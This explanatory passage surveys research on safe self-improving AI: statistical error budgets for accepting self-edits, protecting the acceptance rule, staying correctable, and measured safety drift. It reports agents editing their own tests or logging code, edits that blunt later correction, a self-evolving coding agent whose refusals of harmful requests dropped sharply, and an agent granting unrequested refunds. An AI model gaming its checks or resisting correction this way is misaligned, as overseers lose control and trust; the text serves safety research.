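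The rule requires large improvements. With τ at 0.01, a version with a validation error of 20 per cent can be replaced only by one with an error of 11.8 per cent or less. Each accepted edit lowers the measured error by at least 8.2 percentage points, so the system can make at most two edits before the next would need an error below zero. For a network with a capacity of a billion, the same formula gives a radius of 316, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the system could never accept an edit.

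### A shared budget for errors

Fresh validation cases for every candidate remove the need for a capacity limit, because a candidate can't have adapted to cases that nobody had yet drawn. Seldonian algorithms test a single candidate this way. A system that keeps proposing edits needs many tests, and their risks add up. If all of 100 candidates are bad, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

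$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine divides one error budget, δ, among all its tests. Whatever happened in earlier tests, test k has a probability of at most α_k of accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The α_k add up to no more than δ, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is also at most δ. One suitable series is α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ at 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent and the tenth gets 0.045 per cent.

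The test can work like a bet. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a fifth of its balance on each comparison between the new version and the old. If the new version is no better, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the balance at any time and accept the new version once the balance reaches 1/α. This takes 17 wins in a row when α is 5 per cent, and 43 at the level used for the tenth test.

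Stricter tests also miss more good changes. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate with a small advantage (0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1) within 512 comparisons. The chance was 28.7 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level and 4.6 per cent at the stricter level used for the tenth test, where no test could have exceeded 14.6 per cent.

In one experiment, a program adjusted a numerical method to solve as many of 36 problems as possible. When it accepted changes after only eight comparisons, it accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the shared budget, it accepted none and the final result was slightly better, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each candidate at 5 per cent without a shared budget did equally well with fewer comparisons. In four simulated settings, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with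 a false acceptance from between 3 and 4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the final result was worse in all four settings because the stricter tests rejected more improvements.

They also tried the method on an image classifier. The method accepted one change, after which accuracy on separate photographs rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. It rejected the next, which had looked 0.43 points better during development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the test. This was a single run with two decisions, so it shows the procedure works in practice but not how often it errs. The current version of the paper no longer counts some of its earlier results as certified improvements, because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

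Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax the requirement. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, so each acceptance allows later tests to be more lenient. When their budget of 30 per cent is split equally over 30 rounds, the first test has a level of 1 per cent, which rises to 5 per cent after four acceptances. A language model can shift the budget towards promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if its choices are poor.

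Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows, using two language models and three sets of tasks. They compared it with a simple rule that accepted every update with a higher validation score. Of the updates the simple rule accepted, 45.6 per cent were not improvements, compared with 2.8 per cent for TRUST. The average gain in score was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simple rule, which did better in two of the six combinations of model and task set. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in all their runs, though Gao and colleagues used different statistical tests from the betting one.

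TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It counts an update as bad only if the update lowers the score by at least 10 points, and it allows up to 30 per cent of accepted updates to be bad. It also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing the same validation cases, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out that limit from the data.

### Who guards the acceptance rule

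The statistical guarantees fail if the system can edit its own test. Wu and colleagues put the scoring program, the test data, the acceptance code and the record of the used budget in a protected layer. A restart that reset the record would also break the guarantee by letting the system use the same budget twice. The layer also has to cover whatever the test's result depends on, such as the logging code that an agent rewrote in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Changing the protected layer requires a new argument, because the old test wasn't designed to approve such a change.

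Wang and colleagues describe a regress. If the agent can change its own acceptance rule, something has to check those changes, and something else has to protect that check. They mention three ways to stop the regress: make the rule unchangeable, have something outside the system enforce it, or require every edit to the rule to preserve the same capacity limit. The first two give up complete self-modification because they reintroduce a part the agent can't edit. The third keeps the system fully editable, but if the rule requires proof, the system has to prove that the replacement rule will evaluate later replacements correctly, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem.

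### Staying correctable

A protected gate can still let through an edit that makes later correction harder. Suppose the coin predictor has counts of (9, 1) and multiplies both by 1,000. Its estimate is 0.9 before and after, so testing its current behaviour would reveal no difference. But ten tails in a row would lower the original estimate to 0.45 and the new one only to 0.899.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safe self-modifying system must behave acceptably now and remain teachable, meaning that after any edits it is allowed to make, new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions in a general way. They suggest that a system may lose this property without hostile intent, because corrections reduce its measured success and edits that weaken the effect of corrections score well. Developers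 could test for this loss by giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes on other cases. They could also reserve some of the system's capacity for corrections alone.

The evidence is a small synthetic study of classifiers. One classifier stopped training when its step sizes added up to 2.40, and the other continued to 5.76. Accuracy on ordinary test cases was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first classifier and 0.058 for the second. When both then received the same corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 on other cases and the second by 0.0044.

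The differences are in the predicted direction but small compared with the reported variation (0.0039 and 0.0033 for the two improvements). Neither classifier edited its own update rule, so the study concerns the effects of longer training. Wang and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

Teachability also has a drawback that their argument doesn't fully address. If ten harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training, the model is, in one sense, very easy to teach. A channel reserved for authorised corrections would help, but someone has to decide who may use it and keep everyone else out.

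### Safety measurements in self-evolving agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues measured how safety changes when agents improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent stored records of its earlier work and consulted them on new tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, although the weights of its language model stayed the same. In another case, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds led to good ratings, and began to offer refunds that customers hadn't asked for. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in language models that learned from being rewarded for breaking rules.

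These rates depend on the agents and tests of 2025, but they show that an acceptance rule based only on task scores can miss a large loss of safety, because the score doesn't include refusals. A developer could add a second test that rejects any edit that lowers the refusal rate by 10 points or more. But five edits that each lowered the rate by 9 points would all pass, and together they would produce the fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Regulators of medical software face the same problem, which statisticians call bio-creep, when they approve a series of versions that are each slightly worse than the one before. If the test also compared each new version with the original, it would stop the decline after the first such edit.
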